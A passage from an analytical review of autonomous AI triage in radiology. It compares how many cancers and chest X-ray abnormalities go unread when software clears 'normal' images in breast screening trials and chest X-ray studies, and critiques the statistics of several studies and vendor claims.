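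These savings apply only to mammograms the software could process. About a tenth fell outside its intended use, and a programme would still need two human readers for those. De Vries and colleagues also had no interval cancer results, since women in the UK wait three years between screens. Their simulations assumed that readers would behave as before.

GEMINI's rule drops the second reading only when the software gives a low score and the first reader, who hasn't seen the software's result, doesn't suspect cancer. If the first reader does suspect cancer, a second person reads the mammogram whatever the score. Removing the first reader would remove the check on which the simulated results depend.

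### EDITH: the UK trial

The UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a trial of nearly 700,000 women. The trial's ISRCTN register entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, with recruitment planned from May 2026 to November 2028.

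The EDITH trial will compare ordinary double reading with two uses of software. In one, software replaces the second reader. In the other, software first scores each mammogram for likelihood of cancer, then one person reads those with low scores and two people read those with high scores. Images with a very high score always go to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel decides. The trial assigns whole clinic days at random, so all women screened at a centre on the same day have their mammograms read the same way. Each centre uses one software product, also chosen at random.

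The researchers will look for a difference of at least one detected cancer per 1,000 women and accept no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. They will do the primary analysis before interval cancers are known, and a final analysis after a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up.

At least one person will read every image in all three groups, so even this trial will not test full automation. It could still provide evidence on the question if the researchers publish how many cancers the single reader finds among low-scoring mammograms. Programmes would then have a count like PRAIM's from several products and many more centres.

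### Why results with one reader do not carry over to none

Jessie Gommers, first author on MASAI's final results, said in the press release that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram. Both groups in the trial had that reader, so MASAI can show the effect of going from two readers to one for most women, but not from one to none.

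The remaining radiologist can also recall women because of symptoms they report. Such symptoms were the reason for 169 of the 1,110 recalls (15%) in MASAI's AI group. A woman with a lump can have a low-scoring mammogram, so a programme without a human reader would need another way to act on the symptoms she reported.

An average of studies that keep a last human reader and studies that remove one can look neutral even if removing the reader loses cancers. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled triage studies and found almost no change in cancer detection (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07). They counted as triage both MASAI, which kept one reader for low-scoring images, and simulations in which nobody reads those images. Detection rose from 5.07 to 6.10 per 1,000 in MASAI's early results, but fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per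 1,000 in a Swedish tomosynthesis simulation that left low-scoring examinations unread.

The loss could still be small. PRAIM's 45 cancers are about one per 10,000 women screened, and a programme might decide that the radiologists' time would save more lives elsewhere. A randomised trial could hardly measure a loss of that size, because with a usual detection rate of 6 per 1,000, it would need about 9 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 per 1,000. Having radiologists read every mammogram, as in PRAIM and the Córdoba trial, and counting the cancers they find in the mammograms the software would have reported alone is far more practical.

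## Cancers in mammograms that would go unread

Early counts came from simulations, in which researchers ran software on stored mammograms and checked how many known cancers it scored low. In 2020 Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues used images from 7,364 Swedish women, 547 of whom had developed breast cancer. Leaving the lowest-scoring 60% of mammograms unread would have missed none of the cancers that screening had found. At 70% the miss rate was 0.3% (95% confidence interval 0 to 4.3%), and at 80% it was 2.6%. The Córdoba group's simulation, *AI-based Strategies to Reduce Workload in Breast Cancer Screening* (2021), used 15,987 examinations, more than 70% of which would have gone unread. Radiologists' reading time for tomosynthesis would have fallen from 568 hours to 156, while the number of cancers detected would have risen from 92 to 95 out of 113. But the software also recalled women on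 its own when it scored their images as very suspicious. Those recalls added to the cancers detected, so one cannot tell from the total of 95 how many of the original 92 would have gone unread.

### A million Norwegian examinations

In a much larger study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran Vara's software on 1,017,208 examinations done at ten Norwegian breast centres between 2004 and 2021. Two radiologists had read each examination. Screening had found 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 had appeared as interval cancers within two years.

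The researchers ranked the examinations by score and counted the cancers that would have gone unread at four automated shares. The last column divides the screen-detected cancers by the number of unread examinations:

| Automated share | Screen-detected cancers unread | Interval cancers unread | Screen-detected cancers per 1,000 unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) | 0.04 |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) | 0.15 |
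| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) | 0.25 |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) | 0.46 |

If the software cleared 70% of examinations, about one in every 6,700 of those would have contained a cancer that radiologists had found. The average across all cleared examinations doesn't show how quickly the rate of missed cancers rises when the share is already high. Raising the share from 80% to 90% would spare radiologists from reading about 102,000 more examinations, but those contained 223 cancers, or 2.2 per 1,000.

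Vara's software did slightly worse in PRAIM, where 1.6% of the detected cancers were among the 57% of examinations it tagged normal. One possible reason is that Hovda and colleagues set their cut-offs using the scores of the examinations they were evaluating, whereas a screening programme has to set its threshold in advance.

### Interval cancers with low scores

At the 70% share, the unread examinations would have included 625 interval cancers, nearly six times the 107 cancers that screening had found. Radiologists had already read those 625 mammograms without diagnosing cancer, so leaving them unread would probably have changed little for these women.

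Including interval cancers raises the miss rate from 1.8% to 9.4% (732 of 7,789 cancers). The higher figure measures how well a low score rules out cancer. Without the readers, the programme would miss another 107 cancers, lowering its sensitivity by 1.4 percentage points from 76.7%.

Among women with low scores, about 1.03 per 1,000 had a cancer found at that screening or within two years. If radiologists read these women's mammograms, they would find some of those cancers at once, and the rate of interval cancer after a normal result would be 0.88 per 1,000. Both rates are below the 1.8 per 1,000 for all Norwegian women whose screening found no cancer. A company could truthfully say that its automatic normal reports would be wrong less often than the average radiologist's, but this comparison would favor the software because the radiologists' average includes all the harder mammograms that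 the software passes on.

A human reader could catch only those interval cancers that were visible at screening. Three radiologists in Bergen reviewed the tomosynthesis images of women who later had interval cancers, knowing where each tumour had appeared. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) report that Transpara gave 19 of the 46 cancers a score of 1 to 7. In 12 of these 19, the radiologists saw nothing at the cancer's site that justified a recall. Six had faint or non-specific signs, and one was an obvious cancer that the original readers had overlooked. The other seven obvious cancers they overlooked all had the top score of 10. The women appear to come from the Norwegian tomosynthesis study that Yao and Chae describe, and that study's miss rate of 2.7% did not include interval cancers.

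The Swiss review of interval cancers, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reports similar results for a different product, iCAD's ProFound AI. The software gave scores below 10 out of 100 to 45% of the cancers in which reviewers could see nothing abnormal, but to only 2 of the 37 potentially missed cancers. Scores also tended to be lower in dense breasts, where glandular tissue appears white on the image and can hide a tumour.

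Many low-scoring interval cancers probably grew quickly after screening. In the Norwegian data, 39% of the invasive cancers in the lowest-scoring 70% were grade 3, the grade that looks most abnormal under the microscope, compared with 25% of those in the highest-scoring 3%. Triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that several breast cancer drugs target, made up 19% of the low-scoring group and 7% of the high-scoring group. Hovda and colleagues conclude that cancers missed by both software and radiologists tend to be fast-growing. Rereading the screening image would do little for these women, and a normal report from either software or a radiologist could falsely reassure them if a lump appeared a year later.

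Software might also help find more cancers in other examinations. In the same data, the highest-scoring 3% of examinations included 344 interval cancers, more than three times the 107 screen-detected cancers that automation would have left unread. Both radiologists had scored 226 of the 344 as negative. Not all 344 could have been found earlier, since the study did not check whether the software had flagged the right part of the breast, and a radiologist might still have dismissed the warning.

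### What the low-scoring cancers looked like

The 107 screen-detected cancers in the lowest-scoring Norwegian group were a little less advanced than those the software scored highest. Of the 107, 91 (85%) were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue. Their median diameter was 10 mm, compared with 13 mm in the highest-scoring 3%, and about 17% were grade 3, compared with 20%. But a low score did not mean a tumour was harmless, since 16 had already spread to the lymph nodes.

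The low-scoring cancers also looked different on the mammogram from the highest-scoring ones. Among the invasive cancers with a recorded appearance, 35% of the low-scoring ones showed up as an asymmetry, an area of tissue in one breast with no match in the other, compared with 14% of the highest-scoring ones. Spiculated masses, whose edges radiate outward like a star, made up 22% of the low-scoring cancers and 47% of the highest-scoring ones. Only one low-scoring cancer appeared as calcifications alone.

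Hovda and colleagues point out that masses and asymmetries are often benign, and that radiologists rely on earlier mammograms to judge them. An area that has looked the same for six years is less worrying than one that has just appeared. The software in the early Córdoba simulation had no information from earlier examinations, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation, according to AuntMinnie.

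Both radiologists had independently found 12 of the 107 missed cancers suspicious, scoring them at least 3 on a five-point scale, and Hovda and colleagues write that the software should most likely have scored these higher. Another 40 were borderline even for radiologists, with one scoring the breast negative and the other "probably benign".

An older Swedish simulation found an even higher proportion of obvious misses. Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, ran an early version of Transpara on mammograms from 9,581 women in Malmö. The lowest-scoring 53% included 7 of the 68 screen-detected cancers. Three radiologists reviewed these seven with the pathology reports and judged six to be clearly visible. They could not explain why the software had scored them low.

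All seven Malmö cancers were invasive, and six of the seven women had dense breasts. Three tumours were tubular cancers of 7 mm or less, a type with an excellent outlook. Three others measured 20 mm, and one of these was grade 3. The only tumour that did not show on the mammogram was found because a radiologist noticed an enlarged lymph node. A score based on suspicious masses and calcifications in the breast could easily miss that sign.

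In the Malmö study, the 19% of mammograms with the lowest AI scores contained no cancers, and none of the women in that group later had an interval cancer. This is encouraging for a very cautious threshold, but the study included only 68 cancers, so even an AI with a low miss rate could easily have missed none of them.

### The Córdoba trial

José Luis Raya-Povedano, who led the Córdoba simulation, said in RSNA's *Radiologists Explore Potential of AI to Aid Breast Cancer Screening* that the simulation could not show how radiologists would respond to knowing a mammogram was among the 30% most suspicious. His group then tested this in a trial with new patients, published in *Nature Medicine* as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026).

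The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who attended routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary two-dimensional (2D) mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* shows that the researchers excluded women with breast implants or symptoms of cancer, so the results do not cover them.

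OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes two strategies applied in parallel to every woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. The 19,917 examinations (63.6%) with scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read each of the other 11,384. The AI strategy required 22,768 readings, compared with 62,602 in the standard strategy.

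The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of these, the AI strategy alone found 54, and the standard strategy alone found 24. In total, the AI strategy found 228 cancers and the standard strategy found 198. The AI strategy's detection rate was 15.2% higher (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%).

The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a relative increase of up to 5%. The whole interval is above that margin, so the AI strategy failed the noninferiority test for recalls. Allegretto incorrectly wrote that the recall rate had achieved noninferiority.

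About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. At that rate, the AI strategy detected a net 30 more cancers than standard reading but made roughly 220 more recalls, about 190 of them false alarms. The 63.6% workload saving does not include the clinic time these recalls take up, because the trial counted only screening readings as workload.

### Eleven cancers that nobody would have read

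Of the 24 cancers that only standard reading found, 11 were in examinations that the software had scored 1 to 7 and that no radiologist read in the AI strategy. These 11 are 5.6% of all the cancers that standard reading found. Radiologists in the AI strategy read the other 13 examinations with AI support and did not recall the women.

The 19,917 unread examinations included 11 cancers, a rate of 0.55 per 1,000. Nine of the cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations and the other two in 2D. The workload reductions for each type of image imply that about 9,150 of the unread examinations were tomosynthesis and 10,760 were 2D, so the rates were about 1.0 per 1,000 in tomosynthesis and 0.2 in 2D.

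The counts are very small. The nine cancers found with tomosynthesis are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 to 1.9 per 1,000, and the two found with 2D mammography with a rate of 0.02 to 0.7 per 1,000. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 3% of the time.

If the difference is real, the software may be weaker at reading tomosynthesis, and the researchers asked for more study of this. But tomosynthesis also lets radiologists see cancers that are hidden in 2D images. In the earlier Córdoba simulation, where women had both kinds of image, double reading found 92 of 113 cancers with tomosynthesis and 76 with 2D. Some women in the trial's 2D group may have had similar tumours that neither the radiologists nor the software could see. Those tumours would not count as misses, so the 2D residual rate would look better than it should.

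The overall rate of 0.55 is also more than three times the 0.15 in Norway and the 0.17 in PRAIM. Differences in how programmes decide on recalls may explain part of the gap. In Norway, radiologists meet to discuss every examination that either reader finds suspicious, and dismiss most of them. The Córdoba programme, as described in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, has no such meeting and recalls a woman if either reader wants to. A programme that recalls more readily will find more of the cancers in low-scoring examinations, and so will record more misses by the software.

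The number of cancers found in low-risk examinations may also depend on whether readers can see the software's output. In the year before the trial, radiologists in Córdoba read every examination with AI support and found one cancer among 7,917 that the software rated low risk, a rate of 0.13 per 1,000. In the trial, the standard readers worked without AI and found cancers in low-risk examinations at four times that rate. PRAIM's radiologists likewise found fewer cancers among normal-tagged examinations when they used the software. The Córdoba difference could be due to chance, but radiologists may be less willing to recall a woman when they see a low-risk label. If so, counts made by readers who can see the label understate what an independent reader would find.

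Most of the 11 cancers were subtle. ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that 91% of them, or ten, had been detected by only one of the two standard readers. The company offers this as a sign of how hard the cancers were to see.

One reader chosen at random would have caught the cancer that both readers saw and, on average, half of the ten that only one saw, or about 6 of the 11. Keeping one reader for low-scoring examinations, as MASAI did, might therefore have prevented only about half of the missed cancers.

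Finding all 11 cancers took two readings of each low-scoring examination. At the average reading times in the earlier Córdoba simulation, about 25 seconds for a 2D examination and 64 for tomosynthesis, that comes to roughly 475 hours, or 43 hours per cancer, compared with about 126 hours per cancer in PRAIM. The true time in Córdoba may have been shorter, because clear normals are probably quicker to read than average. By this measure, reading the unread images would have been a better use of radiologists' time in Córdoba than in Germany.

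### A net gain in which some women lose

Splitting the trial's results by score separates the effect of leaving images unread from the effect of AI support:

| Software's score | Examinations | Cancers found by standard reading | Cancers found by AI strategy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (unread in AI strategy) | 19,917 | 11 | 0 | −11 |
| 8 to 10 (read with AI support) | 11,384 | 187 | 228 | +41 |
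| All | 31,301 | 198 | 228 | +30 |

Leaving images unread missed 11 cancers, while reading the rest with AI support found 41 more. The AI-supported readings also produced the extra recalls. Giving radiologists AI support for the higher-scoring examinations and keeping ordinary double reading for the others would have found 239 cancers but saved no readings.

Automation may have helped indirectly with the 41. About 20 per 1,000 examinations on the shortened list led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 6 per 1,000 under standard reading. Radiologists who expect more cancers may look harder or recall patients more readily, and the trial cannot separate that effect from the help of the software's marks. A programme could get some of the same benefit by putting high-scoring examinations in a separate list while still having radiologists read every examination.

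Other results suggest that AI support can raise detection on its own. During a year when Córdoba's radiologists used it but still double-read every mammogram, they found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.8 in a matched group from the year before. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the earlier year began in March 2020, and women who missed or delayed screening during the pandemic may have had their cancers found in the later year. In the Scottish GEMINI study by de Vries and colleagues, all the additional cancers also came from extra human review and none from triage.

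The AI strategy can help some women while harming others. Suppose the software gives a woman's small tumour a score of 5. Under standard reading, one of two radiologists notices the tumour and she has a biopsy within weeks. Under the AI strategy, she receives a normal result, and the tumour goes untreated until she feels a lump or returns for screening two years later. If another woman's cancer is found only because the software marked it, the programme's detection rate rises, but the first woman does not benefit.

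Screening programmes already accept trade-offs of this kind. Any change of equipment or staff means that some cancers are found that would have been missed, and others are missed that would have been found. A woman does not know before screening which group she will fall into, but on the trial's figures the AI strategy gave her a better chance of having a cancer detected, so she might reasonably prefer it to standard reading. She would have less reason to prefer it to AI support with a person still reading every image, unless the hours saved went to something that helped her more.

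The trade-off also depended on the type of image. In 2D, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000, or about 28 women, and only two cancers went unread. In tomosynthesis, the detection rate hardly changed. Since nine cancers went unread there, AI support must have helped find roughly 11 more among the other examinations, which roughly offset the loss. Most of the unread cancers were therefore in women screened with tomosynthesis, who got almost none of the net gain. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* wrongly describes the results as consistent across both types of image.

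Counting cancers also gives every diagnosis equal weight. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, or about 16 and 14 extra cases. Nearly half of the net gain was therefore in non-invasive cancers. The strategy also found a higher proportion of small, low-grade tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Detection rates cannot show how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. If the 11 unread cancers were more aggressive than the extra ones, the trade-off would be worse than the totals suggest.

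ScreenPoint Medical compares the 11 cancers missed with Transpara to the 54 missed without it. This compares only some of the cancers the AI strategy missed with all of those the standard strategy missed. The AI strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found, so the fair comparison is 24 with 54. Neither 24 nor 54 is the right number to compare with the 11 when judging automation alone, because most of the 54 could have been found with AI support whether or not anyone read the low-scoring images.

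### Why the trial could not count interval cancers for each strategy

Every woman went through both strategies, so both were tested on exactly the same cancers. This made the trial efficient, because a difference of 30 could be clear in a group of 31,301 women. But it also meant the trial provided no evidence about what happens to women whose cancers go unread.

The 11 cancers that the software had cleared were diagnosed anyway because the standard readers had recalled the women, so those tumours could not become interval cancers. The AI strategy likewise caught cancers that the standard readers had missed. Both strategies had missed any interval cancer that appeared later, so it counts equally against each. A trial that randomly assigns women to one strategy or the other, as MASAI did, avoids this problem because neither strategy can catch cancers the other has missed.

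If the researchers link the records of the 19,917 women in Córdoba's automated stream to later diagnoses, they can count the interval cancers and check the original mammograms to see how many were visible. Norway had nearly six low-scoring interval cancers for every low-scoring cancer that screening found. The ratio in Córdoba may be lower, because the standard readers there found more cancers per 1,000 low-scoring examinations.

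## Abnormal chest X-rays reported as normal

A chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, from a collapsed lung that needs urgent treatment to a rib fracture that healed years ago, whereas breast screening looks for one disease. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether a woman had breast cancer, but few chest X-ray patients go on to have a CT scan that would confirm what the X-ray seemed to show, so most studies treat radiologists' opinions as the truth.

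Abnormal images are also far more common, making up about seven in ten X-rays in the Danish and Dutch hospital studies. Software in such hospitals has fewer normal images to clear and many more abnormal ones it could clear by mistake.

### No agreed definition of normal

Studies define a normal chest X-ray differently. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) counted an X-ray as normal if the patient needed no further imaging or follow-up. Plesner's group in Copenhagen counted only X-rays without any abnormality as normal in its 2023 study, then loosened the definition in 2024.

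Researchers also disagree about which findings matter. In the Dutch study, Schalekamp and colleagues classed an enlarged heart as "clinically relevant". In a Finnish study, four of the nine misses counted against the software were slightly enlarged hearts. A Moscow team classed missing an enlarged heart as a clinically insignificant error.

The choice of which findings to count can change the results more than the software does. In a Dutch study, Schalekamp and colleagues found abnormalities in 60 of the 314 X-rays that the software cleared at a cautious threshold, or 191 per 1,000. But 45 of the 60 had only clinically irrelevant findings, such as a medical device. Excluding those lowers the rate to 48 per 1,000, and counting only the four urgent findings lowers it to 13.

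The share of X-rays counted as normal also depends on the definition. The three radiologists in the Dutch study judged 28% of X-rays from a large community hospital to be normal. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) found that 69.5% of radiologists' reports at another Dutch general hospital were normal. The hospitals' patients may have differed, but a panel that records every old scar will also find far fewer normal X-rays than a radiologist who reports only what matters to the patient's doctor.

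### The 2023 Danish test of ChestLink

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink, Oxipit's certified product, on X-rays taken at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020. Three chest radiologists sorted the X-rays of 1,529 patients into four groups: critical, other remarkable, unremarkable and normal. They judged 1,100 (72%) abnormal, including 617 with critical findings.

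ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%). The only critical X-ray it missed showed a faint shadow suggesting pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The hospitals' own reports had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones.

The comparison makes radiologists look worse than they were. These hospitals do not routinely report trivial findings, and 190 of the 299 abnormal X-rays that radiologists reported as normal had only trivial findings. Of the remaining 109 X-rays, 39 were critical. ChestLink also flagged 72% of the normal X-rays, compared with 8% for the radiologists. As the researchers acknowledged, a radiologist could probably match the software's sensitivity by flagging X-rays as readily, but such reports would be of little use to doctors.

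ChestLink was so cautious that it cleared only 120 normal X-rays, which were 28% of the normal ones and 7.8% of the total. It also wrongly cleared 10 abnormal X-rays, bringing the automated stream to 130, an automated share of 8.5%. About one in 13 of its normal reports would have been wrong, a residual rate of 77 per 1,000.

Most of those errors were probably minor, since only one of the 10 missed X-rays was critical. But with one critical finding in 130 X-rays, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%, so the study was too small to show how often a serious finding would go unread.

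ChestLink did better with outpatients, correctly clearing 11.6% of their X-rays, compared with 6.2% in a group that included emergency patients. It missed none of the outpatient findings that the panel considered remarkable. The researchers concluded that the software would be particularly well suited to clinics where most X-rays are normal.

### ChestLink compared with radiologists' reports

*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) had already tested ChestLink in Finnish primary care, on 9,579 X-rays from the city of Oulu. ChestLink classified 1,701 of them (18%) as normal.

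The radiologists' original reports described an abnormality in 156 of the cleared X-rays. Two radiologists on the research team looked at these again and dismissed 147 as insignificant or overdiagnosed. Many were healed rib fractures, slight thickening of the lining around the lungs, or small bands of collapsed lung tissue. That left nine misses: four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint shadows in the lungs and one small collection of fluid. The second look reduced the residual rate from 92 to 5.3 per 1,000.

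The dismissals may have been reasonable, because doctors in primary care mostly order a chest X-ray to find out whether there is a disease to treat, and a healed rib needs no treatment. But the review could only improve the software's results, because the radiologists rechecked only X-rays that ChestLink had cleared and the original report had called abnormal. Schalekamp and colleagues consider the result biased for this reason. Where the software and the original report agreed that an X-ray was normal, the researchers rechecked the report but not the image, so a tumour that both had missed would have counted as a correct clearance.

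One of the five authors worked for Oxipit, which also supplied the software that classified the written reports. In its press release, Oxipit (2022) named only the four authors from Oulu and said they had worked impartially.

AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a much larger UK comparison, which medical student Sonam Vadera presented at a conference. Vadera and colleagues compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 reports from hospital and outpatient care. ChestLink classified 9,821 of the X-rays, about 12%, as normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of these (43 per 1,000), and the researchers rated 15 of the abnormalities as clinically significant.

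A clinician had already caught all 15 significant findings, so they show roughly what would be missed if nobody read the cleared X-rays: about one significant finding in every 650. In PRAIM, the German breast screening study, radiologists found one cancer in every 5,800 examinations that the software had tagged normal. Clinicians therefore found something significant in the cleared X-rays about nine times as often as PRAIM's radiologists found a cancer, although many of these findings were probably less serious than a cancer.

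Human readers overlook significant findings at a similar rate. In a Dutch study, Topff and colleagues used another Oxipit product to compare 25,104 X-rays with radiologists' finished reports. Hospital radiologists then confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, or 1.4 per 1,000, most of them lung nodules or masses. This rate is close to the UK rate of 1.5 per 1,000 cleared X-rays, but that doesn't show that ChestLink and radiologists are equally safe. Cleared X-rays should be the easiest ones to read, and the UK count leaves out anything that both the software and the clinician missed. The Dutch count includes only the misses that Oxipit's software detected.

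### Cancers among cleared X-rays

Researchers in the Finnish study found no lung masses among the cleared X-rays, but other researchers have. Kumar and colleagues tested qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai, on 522 X-rays from general practices and outpatient clinics at Frimley Health, an NHS trust in England. qXR cleared 348 (67%), including two of the 64 abnormal ones. One of the two patients had a faint shadow in the upper left chest that turned out to be cancer. The other had a normal CT scan.

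A newer version of qXR detected the cancer when the researchers ran it on the same X-ray. The measured miss rate was 3.1%, but with only 64 abnormal X-rays, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 11%. Five of the paper's seven authors worked for Qure.ai.

Keski-Filppula and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software cleared 584 X-rays that included two lung masses, a lung nodule and an area of consolidation, where fluid or infection fills part of the lung. The software in the Dutch study also missed a mass at the root of the lung. A normal report could delay diagnosis of such a finding by months if it reassured the doctor. Missing an enlarged heart or a healed fracture would rarely matter as much, but a residual rate that covers all abnormalities counts every miss equally.

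### Visa screening in the Emirates

Chest X-rays are also used to screen people without symptoms, such as visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, who have them mainly to check for tuberculosis. Qure.ai's summary of *Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Ray Classification at Visa Screening Centers in UAE* (2024) describes a test of qXR on more than 1.3 million X-rays taken at 33 centres from January 2021 to June 2022. The summary gives a negative predictive value of 99.92%, but clearing X-rays at random would have given 98.5%, because only 1.5% of applicants had an abnormal X-ray.

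The number of missed X-rays comes from *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays. Most of the studies had not published full counts, so the reviewers calculated them from the reported percentages. For the Emirates, they calculated that qXR had cleared 936,252 X-rays, of which 749 were abnormal. The residual rate was 0.8 per 1,000 and the miss rate was 3.8%.

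Both figures depend on the judgement of the centres' radiologists, who were mainly looking for signs of tuberculosis. They may have passed over other findings, which would not count as misses. The software was already in use at the centres, so its results may have influenced the radiologists. The harm to applicants and the people around them would depend largely on how many of the 749 had active tuberculosis rather than old scars.

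*Population-scale cross-sectional observational study for AI-powered TB screening on one million CXRs*, by Munjal, Al Mahrooqi and colleagues, tested a different program, AIRIS-TB, at a screening centre in Abu Dhabi and found a miss rate of 1.57%. Its developer, the health technology company M42, says radiologists missed 1.85% and the software missed no tuberculosis, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI algorithm validated for tuberculosis screening*. The researchers designed AIRIS-TB to automatically report all X-rays without findings, but for daily use at the centre, M42 describes software that highlights suspicious areas for a radiologist to review.

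### Moscow's specificity of 100%

The largest prospective study, *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations of chest organs* (Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues, 2025), used three AI products to sort 575,549 chest images from routine check-ups in Moscow between May and September 2024. The team set the products for maximum sensitivity. The software classified 54.8% of the images as normal, and the team reported that the sorting was fully correct in 99.95% of cases.

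The 2026 review lists the same study with a specificity of 100%, which would mean that all 260,058 images the software flagged were abnormal. Software set for maximum sensitivity usually flags many normal images, as ChestLink did in Denmark. The review also cites an earlier test in which software with a sensitivity of 100% had a specificity of only 77.4%. At that specificity, about 92,000 of the flagged images in Moscow would have been normal.

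The 260,058 figure is the total number of images minus the 315,491 that the software cleared. The reviewers appear to have counted every flagged image as abnormal without checking how many really were. This may have seemed reasonable because the study defined "not normal" broadly, including age-related changes, congenital variations and the effects of past operations. But the count implies that 45% of people at routine check-ups had an abnormal image, whereas the review's introduction cites a range of 1% to 20% for chest X-rays in earlier studies.

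In *The Feasibility of Double Automated Reading of Chest Radiographic Screening Results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read and reported the images as usual, and the software's results did not affect patients' care. After checking in several stages, experts found 411 abnormal images among those the software had cleared, and classed 290 of these errors as clinically significant. The other 121 showed calcifications, enlarged hearts or healed fractures.

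The residual rate is calculated from the cleared images alone, so the doubt about specificity does not affect it. It was 1.3 per 1,000 for all abnormalities and 0.9 per 1,000 for clinically significant ones. Both are minimums, because the experts could also have missed some abnormal images.

The miss rate is much less certain because nobody knows how many of the flagged images were abnormal. If all of them were, the software missed 0.1% of clinically significant cases. If 20% of the people screened had an abnormality, it missed about 0.25%, and if only 1% did, about 5%. The claim of 99.95% correct sorting does not narrow this range. It divides 290 errors by all 575,549 images, leaving out 121 minor errors and any normal images that the software flagged.

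Of the 290 clinically significant errors, 266 were missed infiltrates or focal shadows, which can be signs of pneumonia, tuberculosis or a tumour. Most of the missed focal shadows were no more than 10 mm across and fairly faint, but 12 were larger, including one that measured 13 by 17 mm.

The Moscow team had proposed that a second program check every image and a radiologist read any that either program flagged. The review predicted that this would "completely mitigate clinically significant errors". Bazhin and colleagues tested this by running each of the 411 missed images through a different product from the one that had missed it. The second check caught 130, including only 74 of the 290 clinically significant ones. One product caught none of the 53 images it received. Different programs evidently miss many of the same images, so a second program is a poor substitute for a human reader.

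### The Indian study and its reconstructed results

The review's most alarming result comes from India. According to the review's table, software there cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays and missed a third of the abnormal ones. But the original paper, *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Subramanian, Jaikumar and colleagues, 2025), reports a sensitivity of 99.6%, which would mean the software missed 0.4% of abnormal X-rays.

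Subramanian and colleagues gave no counts of normal and abnormal cases, so the reviewers reconstructed them. The reconstructed counts match the paper's negative predictive value of 99.9% and its precision (the share of flagged X-rays that were abnormal) of 99.8%, but they contradict the reported sensitivity. They also imply that only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal, which is hard to believe because the software looks for 75 findings, including pacemakers and surgical staples.

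The paper's three figures are consistent with each other if about 20% of the X-rays were abnormal. In 1,000 X-rays, the software would report about 800 as normal, including roughly one of the 200 abnormal ones. The automated share would be about 80% instead of 99.8%, and the miss rate 0.4% instead of 33%.

The paper's figures are still unreliable. Its results from live use include sensitivities of 100.35% for tuberculosis and 100.38% for a flattened diaphragm, which are impossible. The age groups add up to 6.0 million X-rays, but the dataset contains 5.0 million. Radiologists also accepted or rejected each finding after seeing the software's output, so they may have agreed with it too readily. The study therefore cannot show whether the software missed a third of abnormal X-rays or almost none.

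### Miss rates and residual rates compared

The table uses each study's own definition of abnormal, and the Dutch row uses the cautious threshold. The reviewers reconstructed the counts in the Emirates row and the first Indian row.

| Study | X-rays cleared (automated share) | Abnormal among them | Miss rate | Residual rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 314 (19%) | 60 | 5.0% | 191 |
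| Denmark, 2023 | 130 (8.5%) | 10 | 0.9% | 77 |
| UK, 82,761 reports | 9,821 (12%) | 426 | 0.9% | 43 |
| Frimley | 348 (67%) | 2 | 3.1% | 5.7 |
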